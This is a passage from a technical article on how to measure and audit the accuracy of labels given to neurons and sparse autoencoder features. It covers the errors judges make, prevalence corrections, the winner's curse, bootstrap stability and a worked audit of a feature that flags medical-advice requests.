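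A fourth measure, faithfulness, tests whether changing the feature's activation makes the model write about the concept. Because it measures the feature's effect on output, it cannot be calculated from the four-cell table.

Puri and colleagues tested 1,000 features from each of two autoencoders, using labels from Neuronpedia and labels that they generated with their own prompts:

| Labels and number of features | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
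|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, 16,000 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Neuronpedia, 65,000 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Their own, 16,000 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Their own, 65,000 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

Clarity is the lowest of the three scores in every row and falls most in the larger autoencoder. Puri and colleagues found a group of features with low clarity but moderate to high responsiveness and purity, which they attribute to labels that are close to the right concept but not precise enough. For example, one feature responded to the expression "under someone's belt" but was labeled just "belt".

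The label does well on a sample chosen largely by activation because natural texts that activate the feature strongly do contain the word "belt". Most texts about belts do not activate the feature, but such a sample includes few of them. Texts written from the label are mostly about ordinary belts, so the label does poorly on them. Purity would probably also be much lower on a random sample of natural text.

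A single simulation score can miss problems that the separate measures reveal. Puri and colleagues took neurons in the language model Llama 3.1 8B and compared the 10% with the highest simulation scores to the whole set. The top 10% had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness, and worse purity.

Low clarity can come from a fault in the label or in the feature, and adding the test by Tian and colleagues could show which. If the "belt" feature fires on new texts modelled on its own examples but not on texts written from its label, the label needs to be narrower. If it fires on neither, the feature misses even close matches to its own examples, and rewording the label won't fix that.

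## Errors in deciding where the concept is present

Every score depends on a concept source, meaning whatever is used to decide which inputs contain the concept. It may be a dataset's annotations, a group of human raters, a language model or the prompt that generated an input. Scores are calculated as if these decisions were correct, so the source's mistakes count against the label. When the concept is rare, even a source with a low error rate can make a correct label score badly.

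### A correct label with an F1 of 0.087

Suppose 100 of 100,000 inputs (0.1%) contain a concept, and a unit fires on exactly those 100. A judge, such as a language model, recognises the concept in 95% of the inputs that contain it and wrongly marks it as present in 2% of the rest. The table compares this case with a concept present in 30% of inputs, using the same judge and a unit that fires on exactly the inputs containing that concept.

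| | 0.1% prevalence | 30% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct marks | 95 | 28,500 |
| Wrong marks | 1,998 | 1,400 |
| Prevalence according to the judge | 2.1% | 29.9% |
| Share of marks that are right | 4.5% | 95.3% |
| PPV of the unit, as measured | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Sensitivity of the unit, as measured | 0.045 | 0.953 |
| Correlation, as measured | 0.21 | 0.93 |
| F1, as measured | 0.087 | 0.95 |

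All these scores should be 1. PPV stays high in both cases because it uses only the marks on active inputs. The drop in scores at low prevalence comes from the 1,998 wrong marks on inactive inputs, which are counted as examples of the concept that the unit missed.

The judge's errors also make labels harder to tell apart. A broader label that covers 1,000 inputs, including the 100 on which the unit fires, should have an F1 of 0.18. With this judge it gets 0.063, and the gap between its F1 and the right label's shrinks from 0.82 to 0.024. For the right label to score at least 0.9, the judge could wrongly mark the concept as present in only about one in 6,000 of the inputs without it.

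At 30% prevalence, the judge's total is almost exactly right because its false positives and false negatives nearly cancel. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that a judge overstates any rate below (1 − Sp)/(2 − Se − Sp) and understates any rate above it, where Se and Sp are the judge's sensitivity and specificity. For this judge, that threshold is 29%.

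Human raters have the same problem. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) measured an error rate of about 13% among crowdworkers, even for clear concepts such as "lizard", in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, an earlier version of *Beyond Top Activations*. If three such raters made independent errors, their majority vote would still be wrong 4.6% of the time. At a prevalence of 0.1%, only about 2% of the inputs that the majority marked as containing the concept would actually contain it.

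### How often language models mark concepts wrongly

Recent comparisons with human labels show that language models produce both false positives and false negatives, and that the proportion of each depends on the concept. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) tested a language model judge that looked for sensitive diagnoses in generated medical text. A human annotator who could not see the judge's answers labelled 300 of the texts. The judge missed no diagnoses, but 19 of its 51 positive answers were wrong, which implies a false positive rate of at least 7%. In 15 of those 19 cases, it had inferred the diagnosis from symptoms alone.

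*Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts* (2026) examined 104 apparent false positives from a model that marked biomedical concepts. More than half occurred because the model overgeneralized from partial evidence in a passage. However, 17.3% were real examples that the dataset's human annotators had missed.

Good results on a test set may not reveal that a model marks a concept as present too often. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026), a language model found several concepts more often than expected from human-coded examples, despite high agreement on the test set. Some of the passages it wrongly marked discussed a criterion without applying it.

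Models can also miss most examples of a concept. The models in *MultiSoc-4D* (2026) missed, on average, 80% of the 46 Bengali social media posts that people had marked as hateful and 75% of the 35 marked as sarcastic. If a judge marked only 20% of a concept's examples and nothing else, a unit that detected the concept perfectly would get an F1 of 0.33 at any prevalence.

The evidence on sparse autoencoder features is more encouraging but harder to interpret. In *C²R* (2026), three people repeated the labelling and scoring of 30 features. Their predictions of whether a feature would be active matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between the resulting scores was only 0.74. For a concept that appears in 0.1% of inputs, a 2.7% disagreement rate is 27 times the concept's prevalence. Kappa would not resolve this problem, because it also depends on prevalence.

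Some disagreements occur because the concept is vague. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 language models with three trained coders and 165 crowdworkers on tasks from 14 political science papers. Recent models agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, and the disagreements were concentrated in the same texts. Clearer coding instructions reduced them. A unit label is often only a few words long and comes with no such instructions.

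### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If a judge's error rates are known, its total can be corrected. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Let p be the apparent prevalence, meaning the share of inputs that the judge marks. It follows the same formula as a unit's firing rate, with the judge's sensitivity and specificity in place of the unit's:

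p = Se·π + (1 − Sp)(1 − π)

Solving for the true prevalence gives

π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the rare case above, p is 0.02093, so the corrected prevalence is (0.02093 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.00093/0.93 = 0.001, which is the true prevalence.

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that researchers can apply the formula separately within groups. Applying it separately to active and inactive inputs also corrects the unit's score. The judge marks 95% of the active inputs, which corrects to (0.95 − 0.02)/0.93 = 1, and 2% of the inactive ones, which corrects to 0. These corrected rates make the four-cell table accurate again and return F1 to 1.

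The correction finds the right totals but doesn't identify which marks are wrong. Lee and colleagues show that it also stays valid when the concept's prevalence differs between the human-checked examples and the probe data, provided the judge's error rates are the same in both. Researchers can therefore check a set that contains many examples of a rare concept, though a set chosen this way may have easier examples or fewer near-misses than the probe data.

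### When the correction fails

The judge's error rates are usually unknown, and for a rare concept the correction is extremely sensitive to specificity. Estimating the example judge's specificity at 98.1% instead of 98% would double the corrected prevalence to 0.2%, and an estimate of 97.9% would make it negative. Estimating specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point, with 95% confidence, would take about 75,000 inputs that people have marked as lacking the concept.

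The variance formula shows where this uncertainty comes from:

Var = [p(1 − p)/n + π²·Se(1 − Se)/m + (1 − π)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/r] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here n is the number of inputs the judge marked, and m and r are the numbers of human-checked inputs with and without the concept. When π is small, the error in sensitivity hardly matters, and the specificity term usually dominates because r is much smaller than n.

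Edwards and colleagues give an example from a survey in East Africa. Of 225 pregnant participants, 12 (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The correction reduced this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The study used to estimate the test's specificity included only 32 people without HIV.

A judge's error rates can also change from one set of inputs to another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how well language models judged two other models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a Youden's index of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, correcting both models' results with error rates measured on only one of them reversed which model appeared better. Labelling pipelines would take a similar risk if they applied a judge's error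 rates for one concept to another, since a judge that recognises French text reliably may be poor at recognising sarcasm.

The formula cannot correct for missed cases if a judge marks nothing, because with p = 0 the corrected rate is zero or negative whatever the judge's sensitivity. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a language model reported no defects in a batch of work by AI agents, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in the same batch.

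### Judges that make the same mistakes as the unit

The worked example and the simple correction both assume that the judge is equally likely to make a mistake whether or not the unit is active. This is often false, because inputs that confuse the judge may also activate the unit.

Suppose a unit fires on all 100 dogs in a set of 100,000 images and on all 100 wolves. The label "dog" has a PPV of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. If the judge mistakes every wolf for a dog and makes no other errors, both scores rise to 1. The judge's overall specificity is 99.9%, so the correction barely changes the prevalence within the inactive images and leaves the PPV at 1. Measuring the judge's errors on active images alone would reveal that its marks contain no information about which of those images show dogs. Its specificity there is 0, so Se + Sp − 1 is also 0 and the formula is undefined.

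*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* gives the general rule that errors in a medical test's reference standard make the test look worse if they are independent of the test's errors, and better if the standard and the test tend to be wrong about the same patients. Judge errors can therefore make a label look better or worse than it is, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

### Missing marks in generated data

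Tests that generate inputs from a label have another source of error. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) uses the label as a prompt for an image generator and compares the unit's activations on the generated images with its activations on ordinary ones. It treats the generated images as containing the concept and the ordinary images as lacking it, but some of the ordinary images usually contain it too.

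The next table shows the effect on a perfect unit and label, with 50 generated images and 50,000 ordinary ones. It assumes that the unit responds equally strongly to generated and ordinary examples of the concept.

| Ordinary images with the concept | PPV | F1 | ROC AUC, concept as truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (0.1%) | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.9995 |
| 5,000 (10%) | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

PPV and F1 count every firing on an unmarked example as an error, so they mostly measure how many marks are missing. ROC AUC changes much less because unmarked examples are a small share of the ordinary images. Oikarinen and colleagues say this is why most evaluations with generated inputs use ROC AUC or the mean activation difference, and they consider tolerance of missing marks desirable for this kind of data.

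The same tolerance makes these metrics miss labels that are too narrow. A unit that fires on all cats but is labeled "black cat" will fire on many images not marked as containing one, just as it would if the label were right and some marks were missing.

Kopf and colleagues checked their method on output neurons of four ImageNet networks, whose correct labels are known. The average ROC AUC was 0.98 or 0.99 for the correct labels and between 0.44 and 0.49 for random ones. This is good evidence that the method rejects unrelated labels, but a random label is seldom as close to the correct one as "black cat" is to "cat". In another test, they left the neuron's own class out of the ordinary images. This removes the missing marks but requires knowing which images to leave out.

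Oikarinen and colleagues suggest using a model to mark the concept in every image. This fills in the missing marks but reintroduces the judge's errors. They also suggest measuring sensitivity on generated inputs and PPV on ordinary ones, then combining them into F1. Neither measurement requires marks on ordinary inputs where the unit is inactive, so this method avoids the many false marks in the worked example. However, sensitivity is still measured on generated examples, which may be easier than natural ones.

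### Incorporation bias

In medicine, incorporation bias occurs when doctors use a test's result to help decide whether a patient has a disease, and researchers then evaluate the test against that decision. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of X-rays and CT scans for detecting faults in shunts, tubes that drain fluid from the brain. The reference standard was the surgeons' decision to operate, which they had made after looking at the same X-rays and scans.

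Estimates of this bias vary. Rutjes and colleagues found that it multiplied the diagnostic odds ratio by 1.4 (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 2.8). *How does study quality affect the results of a diagnostic meta-analysis?* reports a factor of 3.0 (interval 1.6 to 5.5) among 22 studies of microscopy for bacteria in urine.

Labelling has a similar problem when one language model both writes and checks a label. In *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, the judge uses a description it wrote itself to predict which texts activate a feature. *SAGE* (2025) uses GPT-5 to propose explanations, design tests, analyse the results and review the conclusions. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) call such a process self-referential and warn that a language model's errors may go undetected.

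The parallel is only partial, because the feature's activations come from the network under study, and the model cannot make a label fit them simply by approving it. But the model's interpretation of the words is the same when it writes the label and when it checks it. Suppose a feature fires only on contracts, and a model labels it "legal language". If the same model takes "legal language" to mean contracts when it checks the label, its predictions will be accurate, but someone who reads the label as including court rulings and statutes will be misled.

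Checking a label on the same examples used to write it causes a separate problem. If the label describes something that a feature's top examples share only by chance, those examples will still confirm it. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore recommend using different data for writing and evaluating labels. *The Birth of Knowledge* (2025) tests each label on fresh examples, although the same model writes and checks the label.

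Using a second model removes the shared authorship, but that model may make the same mistakes. *C²R* reports correlations above 0.81 between scores from GPT-5-mini and GPT-5, but two models from the same company could easily misread a label in the same way. Kim and colleagues compare labels from several models and acknowledge that agreement between them may also reflect shared biases.

Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, describe the same difficulty in software that detects inflammation around the roots of teeth. Of 44 studies, 33 compared the software with a person's reading of the same image. One family of products had a sensitivity of 92.3% in one such study, but 47.9% in another where specialists judged three-dimensional scans without seeing the software's results. The two studies also differed in their patients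 and design, so the reference standard may not explain the whole gap. To find an infection that the image does not show, human readers need information the software did not use, and hiding the software's answers from them does not provide it.

A simple control can show whether a judge is using the label. Chen gave a scorer the labels of other features and compared its predictions with those it made from the correct labels. On ordinary stretches of text, the predictions' average correlation with the real activations was 0.331 with the correct labels and 0.013 with the swapped ones. The scorer therefore relied on the content of the labels, but it could still have misread them in the same way as the model that wrote them. For some concepts, independent information can show whether the concept is present. For example, a file's extension usually identifies its programming language.

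## Rare concepts and too few examples

Each distortion described so far biases scores in a particular direction, so it would remain even with unlimited probe data. Using a limited number of inputs also adds noise, so another random sample from the same population would give a slightly different score. A metric can therefore be right on average and still lead a researcher to the wrong concept on the one sample available. The risk is greatest when a search compares many candidate concepts and some of them appear in only a few inputs.

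### The best of many noisy scores

Picking the highest of several noisy scores favours candidates whose scores are too high by chance. Statisticians call this overestimate the winner's curse, or the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler, quoted in the online reference entry *Optimizer's curse*, imagine three options that are all worth exactly zero. Each estimate is right on average and has a standard deviation of 1, but the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With 1,000 such options, it would average 3.24.

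*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) notes that the bias is worst when many candidates have similar scores. A candidate far ahead of the rest would probably have won anyway, so its score needs little correction.

The top-scoring candidate can be the right choice even when its score is inflated. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which is about experiments that compare versions of a product, separates the error in the winner's estimated value from the loss caused by picking the wrong version. If every candidate's score is equally noisy, the top scorer is usually still the best guess, and scoring it again on fresh data gives an unbiased estimate. But if some scores are much noisier than others, selection is also biased towards the candidates with noisier scores.

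### Why luck favours rare concepts

Schools show the same effect. According to *Decision System Engineering* (2026), six of the 50 top-scoring schools in Pennsylvania were among the state's smallest 3%, four times their proportional share. A small school's average depends on few pupils, so it is more likely to be unusually high or low.

A rare concept's score, like a small school's average, can be extreme by chance because it is based on few examples. The next table shows how far ROC AUC, with the concept as the truth, can stray from 0.5 for concepts unrelated to the unit. The probe set has 10,000 images, and the last column assumes 1,000 candidates with independent errors.

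| Images with the concept | 95% range for one unrelated concept | Typical best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 to 0.68 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.44 to 0.56 | 0.59 |
| 1,000 | 0.48 to 0.52 | 0.53 |

Suppose the right label is a common concept with an AUC of 0.75, and the other candidates are 1,000 unrelated concepts with ten images each. At least one unrelated concept would score higher than the right label in about nine out of ten probe sets. An ordinary significance test would not help, because it tests the winner as if it were the only candidate. Only one unrelated concept in 1,400 reaches an AUC of 0.78, so a winner with that score would look highly significant.

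IoU gives some protection against lucky samples. If a unit fires on 500 images and a concept appears in ten, their IoU can't exceed 0.02, even if the unit fires on all ten. The protection disappears for sparse features. If a feature fires on ten inputs and a concept appears in ten, their IoU is 0.18 when they share three inputs, 0.33 when they share five and 0.54 when they share seven. Two or three inputs can then determine which of several related labels, such as "Labrador" and "golden retriever", a feature gets.

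Researchers can exclude very rare concepts, as INVERT does by setting a minimum prevalence. They can also use shrinkage, which moves each score towards a typical value and has the largest effect on scores based on few examples. Suppose a unit fires on 5% of inputs overall, on 4 of 10 inputs with a rare concept and on 300 of 1,000 with a common one. Adding 20 imaginary inputs to each concept, with the unit firing on 5% of them, lowers the rare concept's sensitivity from 0.40 to 0.17 and leaves the common concept's at about 0.30. The number 20 is arbitrary. Researchers would have to estimate it from how much the true scores vary between concepts, and a large value would also lower the scores of rare concepts that are correct labels.

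Randomised data can show what score a search would reach by luck. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes running an interpretability method on the real network and on B randomised versions, for example with shuffled labels, and then calculating

p = (1 + number of randomised runs that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

For unit labels, each randomised run should repeat the whole search and record the best score. In the example with 1,000 rare concepts, the best score in a typical randomised run would be about 0.78, so a winning label that also scored 0.78 on the real data would get a p-value of about 0.5. This test only rules out labels with no connection to the unit, so it cannot choose between "dog" and "animal".

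Researchers who test many units face a similar problem. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses a method that limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the features it selects. The paper describes at most 10% of its 129 selected features as false positives, but that limit applies to the average over repeated studies, so the share in any one study could be higher.

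Chance differences are also easy to mistake for real ones. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* simulated small studies by resampling one large population. The best cut-off score varied widely between the simulated studies, and choosing the cut-off that worked best in each study exaggerated the test's accuracy. Many researchers had taken such variation as evidence that different groups of patients needed different cut-offs. Similarly, chance could explain some of the label changes between image collections described earlier.

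### Labelling as learning in reverse

In December 2025, Yan and colleagues derived bounds on this kind of error by treating labelling as machine learning in reverse. Training a classifier means searching many models for the one that best matches a fixed set of human labels, whereas labelling a unit means searching many concepts for the one that best matches a fixed unit. Either search can select a candidate that fits the sample better than it fits the population, so Yan and colleagues could adapt existing results from learning theory.

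For a single candidate, their bounds all have the same form. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured score is within r of the score in the whole population, where

r = √[ln(2/δ) / (2m)]

The effective sample size m depends on the metric. For accuracy, m is all n inputs. For PPV it is the number of active inputs (a + b), for sensitivity the number of inputs with the concept (a + c), and for IoU the number of inputs that are active or have the concept (a + b + c). For ROC AUC it is π(1 − π)n, which is close to the number of inputs with the concept when the concept is rare.

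A search over |C| candidates needs a wider margin, because any of their scores might be far off. If each score has a probability of at most δ/|C| of being off by more than the margin, the probability that at least one is off by that much is at most δ. This is the union bound, and it replaces δ with δ/|C| in the formula. Yan and colleagues assume that the list of candidates is finite, that the probe inputs are a random sample from the population, and that scores lie between 0 and 1.

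The table gives r at 95% confidence for 10,000 inputs and a unit that fires on 5% of them. The IoU at 50% prevalence is for a unit that fires only on inputs containing the concept. The last two columns are for 1,000 candidates that all have the same prevalence.

| Metric | One candidate, π = 50% | One candidate, π = 0.1% | 1,000 candidates, π = 50% | 1,000 candidates, π = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
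| Accuracy | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| PPV | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| IoU | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Sensitivity | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| ROC AUC | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.73 |

At a prevalence of 0.1%, only ten of the 10,000 inputs contain the concept. A measured AUC of 0.90 would then be compatible with a true value of 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. With 1,000 candidates, the bound is almost uninformative, and reducing it to 0.05 would take about 2.1 million inputs.

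Rarity widens the margin much more than the number of candidates does. Increasing the candidates from one to 1,000 makes the margin 1.7 times as wide, while lowering prevalence from 50% to 0.1% makes the AUC margin 16 times as wide.

The bounds also limit how bad the chosen label can be. Its score may be too high by up to r, and the best candidate's may be too low by up to r, so the chosen label's true score is at most 2r below the best candidate's.

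These are worst-case bounds, and typical errors are smaller. For an unrelated concept with ten examples, 95% of measured AUCs fall within 0.18 of the true value, not 0.43. The union bound is also conservative because it doesn't account for overlap between concepts. A sample that overstates the score for "dog" will often overstate the score for "Labrador" too. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that accounting for such relationships could tighten the bound. In their test on the output neurons of an ImageNet network, AUC estimates settled much faster than in their synthetic data. They suggest this is because those neurons separate their classes especially well, which leaves little room for the score to vary.

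The bound for a finite list does not directly cover labels written by a language model, because these can be any phrase. However, a pipeline that writes one label and scores it on fresh examples tests only one candidate, so its score has no winner's curse. If the pipeline writes ten labels and reports the best score, that score is subject to the winner's curse again.

### Fast convergence does not make a good metric

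Yan and colleagues tested the theory with simulated units and concepts. For each dataset size, they drew 1,000 random datasets and recorded the margin of error that contained 95% of the estimates. When a concept had a prevalence of 5%, estimates of accuracy converged fastest as the datasets grew, followed by AUC, then by sensitivity, PPV and IoU at similar rates. At a prevalence of 0.1%, accuracy was still the fastest, but AUC and sensitivity converged much more slowly than PPV and IoU.

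Accuracy is a poor guide to rare concepts, even when it stabilizes quickly. In the rare-concept case, the concept scores 0.9508, while a label that marked no inputs would score 0.9500.

The advantage of PPV and IoU in the rare case is also smaller than it looks, because both have a true value of only about 0.018. With 10,000 inputs, the standard error of PPV is about 0.006, a third of its true value, while the standard error of sensitivity is 0.095, about a tenth of its true value of 0.9. When all candidates have low scores, the differences between them are also small, so a small error can change which one ranks first.

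In a second simulation, Yan and colleagues gave each unit 1,000 candidate concepts with prevalences from 0.01% to 10%. They measured how far the chosen concept's true score fell below the highest true score among the candidates. This gap shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs, so halving it takes about four times as many inputs.

They also labelled real neurons with CLIP-Dissect, using probe sets of different sizes. One neuron's label was "python" with 100 images, "sculpture" with 1,000, "reptiles" with 10,000 and "python" again with 50,000. They present such examples as evidence that more data gives more accurate labels, but a few examples can only illustrate the point.

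### Resampling the probe data

To see how much a label depends on the particular sample, Yan and colleagues use the bootstrap, a standard way to estimate uncertainty from a single dataset:

1. Draw n inputs at random from the n probe inputs, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Label the unit using these inputs.
3. Repeat K times and count how often each label wins.
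4. Starting with the most frequent label, add labels to a set until the set accounts for a chosen number of the runs, such as 95 out of 100.

Resampling produces a set of plausible labels instead of a single answer. The pipeline computes activations only once, so 100 resamples added about 30% to CLIP-Dissect's running time in one test.

Label stability varied greatly between networks. With Network Dissection, a neuron's most frequent label appeared in an average of 91% of runs for the vision transformer ViT-B/16, 79% for ResNet-50 and 28% for ConvNeXt-Base. With CLIP-Dissect, the figures were 51%, 67% and 54%. For Network Dissection, it took an average of 1.3 labels to cover 90% of the runs on ViT-B/16 and 7.0 on ConvNeXt-Base.

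Yan and colleagues also derive a guarantee that the set contains the right label, assuming that this label is on the list and that its true score exceeds every other candidate's by some margin. "Right" therefore means the label that would score highest on the metric given unlimited data. If the metric is PPV, that label could be much too broad.

The paper's main text and appendix give different formulas for the guarantee, but the reasoning is simple. If a set of labels accounts for 95 of 100 runs and omits the right label, at most five runs produced the right label. That would be extremely unlikely if the runs were independent and each had a better than even chance of producing it.

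The runs are not independent, however, because every resample comes from the same probe set. If only three inputs contain a concept and the unit happens to fire on all of them, sensitivity will be 1 in every resample that includes any of the three. The bootstrap will then show no uncertainty, even though a unit with a true sensitivity of 0.5 would fire on all three one time in eight.

For the same reason, resampling cannot show that a concept's prevalence in the dataset differs from its prevalence in the target population. Dogs appear in 12.0% of the 10,103 Pascal images that Ramaswamy and colleagues used. In 95% of resamples, their prevalence would be between 11.4% and 12.6%, far from the 0.5% in ADE20k. A label could score highest in all 100 runs on Pascal and still score below another label on images where dogs are rare.

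### Scores that change with the draw

Using a language model to write and score labels adds further sources of noise. Van der Ben and colleagues measured them in July 2026 with about 250 sparse autoencoder features from each of two language models, Pythia-160M and the much larger Apertus-8B. They used the simulation, detection, fuzzing and FADE purity scores.

They varied one part of the pipeline at a time. The text came from four corpora: the Pile, C4 (web text), Wikipedia and GitHub code. They drew five random sets of ten examples from the 100 in the Pile that activated each feature most strongly. They also compared two explainer models, Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini, and three rewordings of each explanation. Gemini Flash did all the scoring.

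They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

An ICC of 1 means every feature gets the same score each time, and values below 0.5 count as poor. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when scores show almost no consistent differences between features. Each cell gives the value for Pythia-160M, then Apertus-8B.

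| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Simulation and purity scores had almost no reliability across draws. For one Pythia feature, all five explanations were nearly identical descriptions of algebraic equations, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Comparing the explanations would not have revealed this variation, which Van der Ben and colleagues attribute to the examples used for scoring.

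Part of the low reliability may have another cause. On Pythia, the average simulation score over all features was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another. With 239 features, independent random draws should move the average by only a few hundredths. The five draws also ranked in the same order by average score on both models. This suggests that something other than luck differed between the runs. Such a shift lowers the ICC because the formula counts it as variation within features.

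Rankings are better evidence of instability because they don't change when every score shifts by the same amount. Two random lists of ten features out of 239 share 0.4 features on average. The ten features with the highest simulation scores in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as random lists would, at 0.82 times the chance level on Pythia and 0.97 times on Apertus.

Detection scores on Apertus had a stable average but unstable rankings. The average stayed between 0.599 and 0.604 across the five draws, but the overlap between top-ten lists was 0.99 times the chance level, so a researcher who picks the ten "most interpretable" features from such scores is choosing mostly by luck. The small number of examples probably explains much of this instability. With ten active and ten inactive passages, one different answer changes a feature's score by 0.05, which is about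 the standard deviation between features.

The draw is also the largest source of variance in simulation scores on Pythia. Its share is 50% in van der Ben and colleagues' table but 59% in their text. In the table, the type of autoencoder accounts for 15% of the variance for detection on Apertus and at most 3% in every other case. The researchers call the estimates approximate because they did not test every combination of choices. They also used only one scorer and one layer of each model, so the shares could differ with other scorers or layers.

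### When a difference between corpora is real

Van der Ben and colleagues caution that low reliability across corpora means something different from low reliability across draws. The draw is arbitrary and should not affect a feature's score. But a feature that scores well on the Pile and badly on GitHub code may be specific to one kind of text, in which case both scores are correct.

One Pythia feature got a label about species of bacteria when the text came from the Pile, and a label about computer viruses when it came from GitHub code. The simulation scores were similar, 0.87 and 0.79. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that the feature represents a broader idea of viruses or infection, and that each corpus shows only part of it.

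They doubt that specialisation explains all the variation, because they found unstable rankings even between the Pile and C4, both general web text. They report that the overlap in top-ten simulation scores for this pair is 0.68 times the chance level, but their table lists 0.68 as Pythia's average over all the corpora, so it is unclear how the two most similar corpora compare with the rest.

Drawing several samples from each corpus would help separate specialisation from noise. If a feature's scores differ as much between two samples from Wikipedia as between Wikipedia and the Pile, the difference between the corpora is not evidence of specialisation.

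## How to audit a set of labels

Auditing a label means checking whether it is accurate enough for a particular use, on the inputs it will be used on. A sparse autoencoder can have tens of thousands of labels, too many to audit in full, but an auditor can check every label that a decision depends on, plus a random sample of the rest. If 20 of 50 randomly chosen labels pass, about 40% of the labels they were drawn from would pass, with a 95% interval of 28% to 54%. The 50 labels with the best scores would be a poor sample, since some of them scored well by luck.

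### Ten steps

1. State the label's claim, its intended use and the target population, because a label can be true of some inputs and false of others.
2. Estimate the concept's prevalence and the unit's firing rate in the target population, because these limit how high most scores can go.
3. Choose the metric according to which errors do the most harm, and set a pass mark before seeing any results.
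4. Sample both active and inactive inputs with known probabilities, so that weights can restore their natural proportions.
5. Include near-misses and rival labels, both broader and narrower, because a label can beat unrelated concepts and still be wrong.
6. Measure the judge's errors on active and inactive inputs separately, because a few false marks on inactive inputs can outnumber the real examples.
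7. Calculate the scores at the target prevalence, because PPV and F1 from a balanced set don't apply elsewhere.
8. Report all four cells with intervals, so that readers can calculate other metrics and see how uncertain they are.
9. Repeat the audit on a second probe set, because a label may depend on the first set's mix of examples.
10. Allow "no label" as a result, because the best candidate may still be a bad description.

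### A feature that passes its first test

Suppose a developer wants to flag messages that ask a chat assistant for medical advice, so that reviewers can check the assistant's answers. The developer plans to use a sparse autoencoder feature labeled "request for medical advice". The first test uses 100 requests that a language model wrote from the label and 100 random messages. The feature fires on 96 of the requests and 1 of the random messages, so its sensitivity is 0.96, its PPV is 0.99 and its F1 is 0.97.

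The claim is that when the feature fires on a user's message, the user is asking for medical advice. The target population is the assistant's traffic. To represent it, the auditor uses one month's traffic, which is a million messages.

Measuring the firing rate doesn't require a judge. The feature fires on 14,000 of the million messages, or 1.4%. To estimate prevalence, people read 1,000 random messages and find five requests, or 0.5% (95% interval 0.2% to 1.2%). This estimate is rough, but it casts doubt on the first test. If 0.5% is right, PPV cannot exceed 0.5/1.4 = 0.36, even if the feature fires on every request.

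The choice of metric depends on the consequences of each kind of error. A false flag wastes about a minute of a reviewer's time, and a missed request leaves an answer unchecked. The developer requires at least half the flags to be correct and the feature to catch at least 75% of requests. Setting these requirements first also prevents the auditor from searching for a metric that gives a good result. Many are available, as Reinke and colleagues counted 97 metrics in about 15 years of biomedical image analysis competitions.

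### Sampling the traffic and checking the judge

Missed requests are hard to find because they are scattered among 986,000 inactive messages. The auditor therefore uses a word search to split them into 36,000 messages that contain a health-related word and 950,000 that do not, and samples the first group much more heavily.

A language model judges the 3,320 sampled messages without seeing the feature's activations. It marks each message with any labels that fit, choosing from the original and three rivals: "request for advice about medicines", "description of symptoms" and "health or medicine". People then check every message the judge marked. The judge had found 95% of the requests in a separate set of 200, so the auditor divides the number of confirmed requests by 0.95 to allow for those the judge missed.

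| Part of the traffic | Messages | Sampled | Marked as requests | Confirmed | Estimated requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 14,000 | 700 | 250 | 190 | 4,000 |
| Feature inactive, health word | 36,000 | 720 | 45 | 19 | 1,000 |
| Feature inactive, no health word | 950,000 | 1,900 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

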